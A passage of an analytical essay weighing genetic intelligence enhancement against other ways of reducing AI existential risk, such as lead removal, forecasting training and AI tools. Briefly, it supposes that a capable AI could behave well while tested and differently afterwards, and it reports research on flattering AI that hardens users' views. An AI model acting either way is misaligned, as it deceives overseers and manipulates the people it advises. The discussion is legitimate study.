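Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on how it behaves. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes this work. In 2023, researchers found combinations of neurons that seemed to represent single ideas, such as God. By 2025, they knew that the "God" combination could respond to almost any awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text unrelated to religion. Lie detectors built from these combinations generally did no better than simpler ones. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that the field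 had misread its early evidence, and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this work important but thinks some of the excitement went too far.

So a group of researchers changed their minds twice in about three years, both times after examining more networks. This suggests that even very able researchers need feedback, and that safety research gets a fair amount of it. AI can do some of the trial and error. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an AI system had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, each measured by its own test. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* points out that these results don't show the models would behave well outside those tests.

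### Will the lessons carry over?

The dispute about having only one attempt now depends largely on whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT says that most of the important alignment problems will appear only in actual AGI. An AI too weak to take over can't show what it would do with a real opportunity. A more capable one might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over.

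Castle Bravo also illustrates the risk of extrapolating from a much smaller test. Planners predicted its fallout by scaling up measurements from a surface explosion of about 1.2 kilotons in Nevada, although some experts had little confidence in such extrapolations. Bravo was about 12,500 times as powerful, and most of its cloud rose into the stratosphere, which the smaller explosion's cloud had not reached.

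Moving in smaller steps helps only if people measure the right things. The United States had already tested a 10-megaton device in 1952, but scientists had found little of its fallout, most of which probably came down in the open ocean. They therefore missed what a recent test of nearly the right size could have taught them about fallout.

Suppose, for illustration, that safety methods have a 50% chance of failing on a new model, and that each round of feedback halves this chance. After five rounds it is down to 1.6%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the lessons don't apply to the first AI capable of taking over, in which case the chance of failure goes back to 50%. The overall risk is then

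0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 11%

In this example, more rounds of feedback could never bring the risk below 10%. If better theorists halved the chance of failure in the case where the lessons from feedback don't apply, the risk would fall to about 6%.

Garriga-Alonso would probably put the 20% much lower, and Yudkowsky much higher. Tests on today's models can't settle which estimate is right, but they can provide some evidence. If researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted how the next model would misbehave, it would be more reasonable to expect their methods to keep working than if each new model surprised them.

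### Testing whether people know when they are wrong

Researchers with only one attempt would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a plan for aligning AGI depends on ten separate claims. If a researcher is right 95% of the time when she feels sure, all ten claims will be true only about 60% of the time. If she is right 99% of the time, the figure rises to about 90%.

Other people would need evidence that she was this reliable. If they checked 300 claims she was sure of and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that she was wrong less than 1% of the time, because someone with a 1% error rate would get through 300 claims without a mistake only about 5% of the time. Enhanced researchers could build up such a record in mathematics, in physics or by predicting the behaviour of new AI models. Less able people could also often follow their reasoning. Kahneman and Klein mention that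 weaker grandmasters could see why Garry Kasparov's moves were good once someone led them through the position, though they couldn't have found the moves themselves.

But a good record in one subject does not guarantee success in another. Newton's record in mathematics and physics was superb, yet anyone who judged his alchemy by it would have wrongly expected him to make gold.

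## Who would be enhanced, and would other measures do more?

Parents, clinics and governments would decide which children were enhanced, long before anyone knew what those children would do. The children might not become the researchers advocates usually picture, working to prevent a catastrophe. A bad distribution of enhancement could raise existential risk even if enhanced people were no more dangerous than anyone else.

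### How the distribution could raise the risk

If most people disapprove of enhancement, the first parents to use it will be those who don't mind disapproval. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that these parents may also be reckless or unscrupulous, and that their children may take after them. If other people then persecuted the children, the children might grow up bitter and care less about what happened to everyone else.

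Suppose 5% of parents are reckless, and half of them would use enhancement even if it were taboo, compared with 1% of other parents. About 72% of enhanced children would then have reckless parents. If the taboo faded and 30% of other parents used enhancement, the figure would fall to 8%. The same number of enhanced children would have reckless parents, but they would grow up among many enhanced people with more ordinary values.

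A taboo can leave a practice to people who are willing to break norms, as happened with the scientist He Jiankui. In 2018 he announced that he had secretly edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. However, his case is better evidence about the scientists who go first than about the families.

Governments could also control who is enhanced. TsviBT worries that a government that forced enhancement on people might also force them to work on AGI. Riccardo Zucco, who debated him on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, expected dictatorships to impose traits that made their countries more competitive. Democracies might then feel they had to make some enhancements compulsory too.

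TsviBT replied that such governments could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing but, as far as he knew, did not. He thought controlling reproduction would take mass violence. But China enforced its one-child policy for about 35 years, partly through forced abortions and sterilisations, so some governments are willing to use such violence. TsviBT accepted that better technology would make coercion more tempting. He suggested international rules against it, and said scientists should refuse to develop a polygenic score for obedience.

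Rivalry between countries could do harm much sooner, because a government that feared a rival's enhanced children might try to build AGI before they grew up. In the earlier calculation, speeding up enhancement produced a solution in 40 years instead of 50. If rivalry made AGI about a quarter more likely to arrive in each of those 40 years, the total danger would be the same as over 50 years without rivalry, and the benefit would disappear. Sharing the technology would weaken this motive, but only if the rival believed the offer was genuine.

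A political fight within a country could also distract people from AI. If 60% of voters supported a ban on AGI, and a third of them left because the campaign also promoted enhancement, support would fall to 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares reduce this danger by telling people they can back a shutdown without backing enhancement.

### Open access and parental choice

TsviBT would address many of these problems by making enhancement cheap, legal and available to everyone, and letting parents decide whether to use it. He doesn't think inventors must share a method on the first day, but says keeping it from others "would justifiably cause a lot of conflict". He also wants a liberal, diverse democracy to develop it first, so that other countries have a good example to copy.

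He would give parents wide freedom, possibly including some choice over appearance and personality. He argues that a society can tighten its rules if something goes wrong, but if it bans something from the start, it never learns how allowing it would have gone. Zucco would begin with preventing disease, and perhaps raising intelligence. He warned that choosing trivial traits would make children look like consumer products and might turn the public against all uses of the technology, as happened with genetically modified crops in many places. TsviBT said Zucco might be right, and roughly estimated that 45% of people support using the technology against disease and 30% support using it to raise intelligence.

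Another commenter, David T, expected the main users to be rich parents already focused on their children's success. He added that children told since birth that they were superior "don't sound immune to 'alignment problems' either". TsviBT agreed that rich people would benefit first, but was confident that the price would fall, perhaps well below what IVF costs now.

Parental choice is also a problem for the argument that enhancement would reduce existential risk. Parents may prefer a healthy child to a genius, and their children may choose to work in music rather than AI safety. TsviBT accepts this. He wants a "motivational firewall" between his own reason for promoting the technology and what anyone asks of parents, so that nobody can pressure them for the good of humanity. This rule is sensible, but it would be hardest to keep if his argument persuaded governments, because a government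 that believed it needed enhanced children to prevent extinction would have a strong reason to pressure people into having them.

### Eugenics and racism

The history of eugenics makes this more than a theoretical worry. More than 30 American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws in the twentieth century, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people, many of them for "feeble-mindedness". Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people before it began murdering disabled people. The American cases show that democracies can also adopt coercive policies and find doctors to carry them out.

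In the forum exchange, a commenter called huw said the Effective Altruism movement had already discussed genetic enhancement many times, often very controversially. huw argued that each new discussion of eugenics damaged the movement's health work in poorer countries and drove away members of groups that had suffered oppression and genocide. Because of the subject's history, huw thought this happened even if nobody mentioned race. huw doubted that anyone in the movement could discuss the subject without doing such harm, and wanted its leaders to condemn race science and eugenics loudly.

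TsviBT said huw's concern about driving people away made "total sense", and asked to hear from anyone who had felt that way. He opposes paying particular groups to have or not have children, and wants disability groups to help shape the rules. He avoids the word "enhancement" because it seems to imply that some people are better than others. He conceded that a newcomer might not be able to tell whether the movement's work was eugenic, even if it wasn't. His reply scored 25 in readers' votes, compared with 12 and 7 for huw's two comments, but votes on a forum like this don't measure how the people huw was worried about would react.

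The two were partly answering different questions. TsviBT was defending a policy of voluntary choice, which differs greatly from forced sterilisation. huw was objecting to the effects of the discussion itself, which a good policy doesn't remove. Neither offered evidence of whether such discussions have damaged any health programme or how many people they drive away.

A third commenter accepted that TsviBT wanted to avoid coercion and racism, but pointed out that he wouldn't be in charge. Voters would decide how democracies used the technology, and "a handful of scumbags" would decide in dictatorships. The commenter imagined Bulgarians adopting enhancement while Romanians banned it, and expected the Bulgarians to treat the Romanians as inferiors. Groups that see others as genetically inferior have repeatedly discriminated against them or done worse.

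TsviBT wasn't very worried about this, because enhanced children would vary a lot, with no clear line between them and everyone else. That is plausible for small gains. If enhanced people averaged 15 points more than others, with the usual spread in both groups, a random unenhanced person would still outscore a random enhanced person about 24% of the time. With a gap of 50 points, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Racists have also treated people as inferior when there was no real difference in ability.

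Unequal data could make the problem worse. TsviBT noted that, for now, scientists have to collect genetic data and build a new polygenic score for each ancestry group. If a score explained only a quarter as much of the variation in IQ in one group as in another, parents from the first group would gain half as much from embryo selection for the same price. TsviBT hopes that better genetic models will reduce this inequality.

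### Removing lead

Tyler Kolota, another commenter, mentioned a much less controversial way to raise intelligence: reducing lead exposure. The charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) tests paint in poorer countries, persuades governments to limit the lead in it and helps manufacturers switch ingredients. Kolota said LEEP could raise IQ for less than about $1 per point.

LEEP measures its results in years of healthy life and income, not IQ points, but we can make a rough estimate. In its 2024 model, LEEP estimated that 13 national programmes, costing about $4 million including government spending, could keep 46.6 million children from growing up with lead paint at home. That is about 9 cents per child. Founders Pledge's *Lead Exposure Elimination Project*, an outside assessment, puts the cost at $1.66 per child.

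According to the World Bank, a blood lead level of 5 micrograms per decilitre permanently lowers IQ by 3.2 to 3.8 points. Children get lead from paint, spices, cosmetics and other sources. In an earlier model for Malawi, LEEP (2021) guessed that paint caused 20% of children's exposure, with a range of 4% to 60%. The table is based on the assumptions that a child would otherwise lose 3.5 points to lead, and that eliminating exposure from paint prevents a share of that loss equal to paint's share of exposure.

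| Share of lead from paint | IQ points saved per child | Cost per point at 9 cents a child | Cost per point at $1.66 a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.14 | $0.61 | $11.86 |
| 20% | 0.7 | $0.12 | $2.37 |
| 60% | 2.1 | $0.04 | $0.79 |

Kolota's figure is therefore plausible but far from certain. Even $12 a point would be very cheap.

There is good evidence that paint makers are changing. LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that in Pakistan, brands selling lead paint for homes fell from about 88% of the market in 2021 to 41% in 2024. In Malawi, brands using lead ingredients fell from 89% to 4%. However, brands with 48% of the Malawian market still broke the legal limit because of contamination at two large manufacturers. That share was up from 35% a year earlier, though the brands exceeded the limit by much less than in 2021. These studies measured the lead in paint, and the benefits to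 children are estimates from a model.

It is also hard to know how much of the change LEEP caused. In its Malawi model, LEEP assumed that the government would otherwise have acted eight years later, which it says is a guess. But the problem is large. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that lead will cost children who turned five in 2019 between $305 billion and $499 billion in lifetime productivity across 121 low- and middle-income countries.

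TsviBT called removing lead a "fantastic intervention" if Kolota's figure was right, but he mainly wants more extremely intelligent people, and lead can be removed only once. Cost per IQ point is a poor measure of progress towards his goal. At $1.66 a child and 0.7 points each, $4 million would add about 1.7 million points, spread over 2.4 million children. If those children would otherwise average an IQ of 100, about 500 more of them would score above 145. Nobody can buy a 50-point gain for a child today, but if the same number of points went to 34,000 children at 50 points each, about 21,000 would score above 145.

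Removing lead would also take a long time to affect AI. LEEP assumes the benefits arrive about 20 years later on average, so these children would start work no sooner than children selected as embryos this year. But lead has been linked to violence and behavioural problems, and no one expects a higher polygenic score for intelligence to fix those.

### Training and better procedures

Adults can start learning to reason better today. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that about an hour of training in forecasting made volunteers in the Good Judgment Project 6–11% more accurate than untrained volunteers in each of four years.

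We can roughly compare the effect of training with that of a higher IQ. The correlation of 0.17 between training and accuracy implies that trained forecasters did better by about a third of a standard deviation. If extra IQ improved forecasting as much as the tournament's correlation of 0.22 suggests, people would need about 24 more points to get the same benefit, or about 8 using the later correlation of 0.67. An hour of training is obviously a more efficient way to get it, but a second hour probably wouldn't add as much as the first, and no one has shown that the training improves judgements about human extinction.

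Institutions can also change their procedures quickly, but the results depend on how people use those procedures. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario later told its hospitals to use such checklists, but David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 of those hospitals. Neither study was a randomised trial, and Ontario's death rate was already low. But staff can also tick boxes without having the conversations that a checklist is meant to start. An AI company could likewise adopt an independent safety review and treat it as a formality.

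### AI tools for judgement and coordination

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes speeding up the development of AI applications that would help people deal with existential risks. Some would improve forecasting and fact-checking. Others would help rival countries negotiate, or check compliance with a treaty without revealing the countries' secrets. Forethought thinks getting a tool a few months sooner could matter if it then arrived before the danger it was meant to reduce, though it doesn't expect to bring tools forward by decades. Developers can also build these tools without others' agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires a consensus. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

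It also describes how the tools could do harm. A small group could use better coordination to seize power and keep it. A tool that let governments make unbreakable commitments could help them make more credible threats or permanently commit humanity to a bad choice.

Trials of AI assistants have had mixed results. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities. Those who could consult a strong AI model were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People improved even when the researchers had told the strong model to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. We can't be sure how general the benefit is, because there were only six questions and an unusual one strongly affected the results.

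People who get better answers don't always show better judgement. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems. They got about three more right than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. This is worrying for decisions about existential risk, where people may get no feedback to correct their overconfidence.

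Flattery may be a bigger problem. In experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a flattering AI about a personal conflict made people surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering AI more, which gives companies a reason to keep it flattering. A minister who consulted such a system about a rival country could become both more stubborn and more trusting of its advice.

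The design of the tool matters a lot. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes in a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students, to different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better while they had it, but 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and did not significantly lower exam results. Mathematics practice is very different from government, but officials who let AI do their thinking might similarly lose the ability to notice when it was wrong.

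All of these trials used older, much weaker models. Newer assistants probably give better advice, but people may check it less.

### Which measures compete with genetic enhancement?

| Measure | Who benefits first | How soon | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing lead paint | Children in poorer countries | About 20 years | Measured changes in paint, modelled gains in IQ | Roughly $0.04–$12 per IQ point |
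| Forecasting training | Adults who take it | At once | Randomised trials on short-run questions | About an hour per person |
| Better procedures | People affected by the decisions | Months to years | Mixed, and dependent on how people use them | Usually low |
| AI tools | People with access | Now | Mixed trials, mostly of short tasks | Low per use |
| Large genetic gains | Children whose parents choose them | 2050s or later | None in people | Unknown |

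AI tools may compete with genetic research for the same money. In his post about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's enhancement round, TsviBT said that software could in principle meet his standard, for example by helping groups communicate and reason together much better. But he said it would have "a large burden of proof".

Lead removal has different donors, so it probably loses little money to enhancement. LEEP spent $4.9 million in 2025, more than the $2–4 million planned for the whole enhancement round. But if huw is right, a scandal about eugenics could damage lead removal, one of the cheapest known ways to raise children's intelligence. LEEP needs the trust of governments in 40 countries across Africa, Asia and Latin America, and it belongs to the same movement that keeps debating genetic enhancement.

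The other measures mostly complement enhancement. Enhanced people would also benefit from forecasting training, and their advice would be more useful to institutions that encouraged dissent. AI tools that could verify compliance with a treaty might make a long pause in AI development possible, which would give enhanced children time to grow up.

TsviBT thinks an extra dollar does more good supporting enhancement or a global ban on AGI research than supporting alignment research, though he calls this controversial. Zucco sees enhancement as a secondary strategy that deserves some money in case AGI takes longer than expected. Someone who expects AGI by 2032 has little reason to fund genetic enhancement or lead removal for their effect on AI, but could pay for forecasting training next month.
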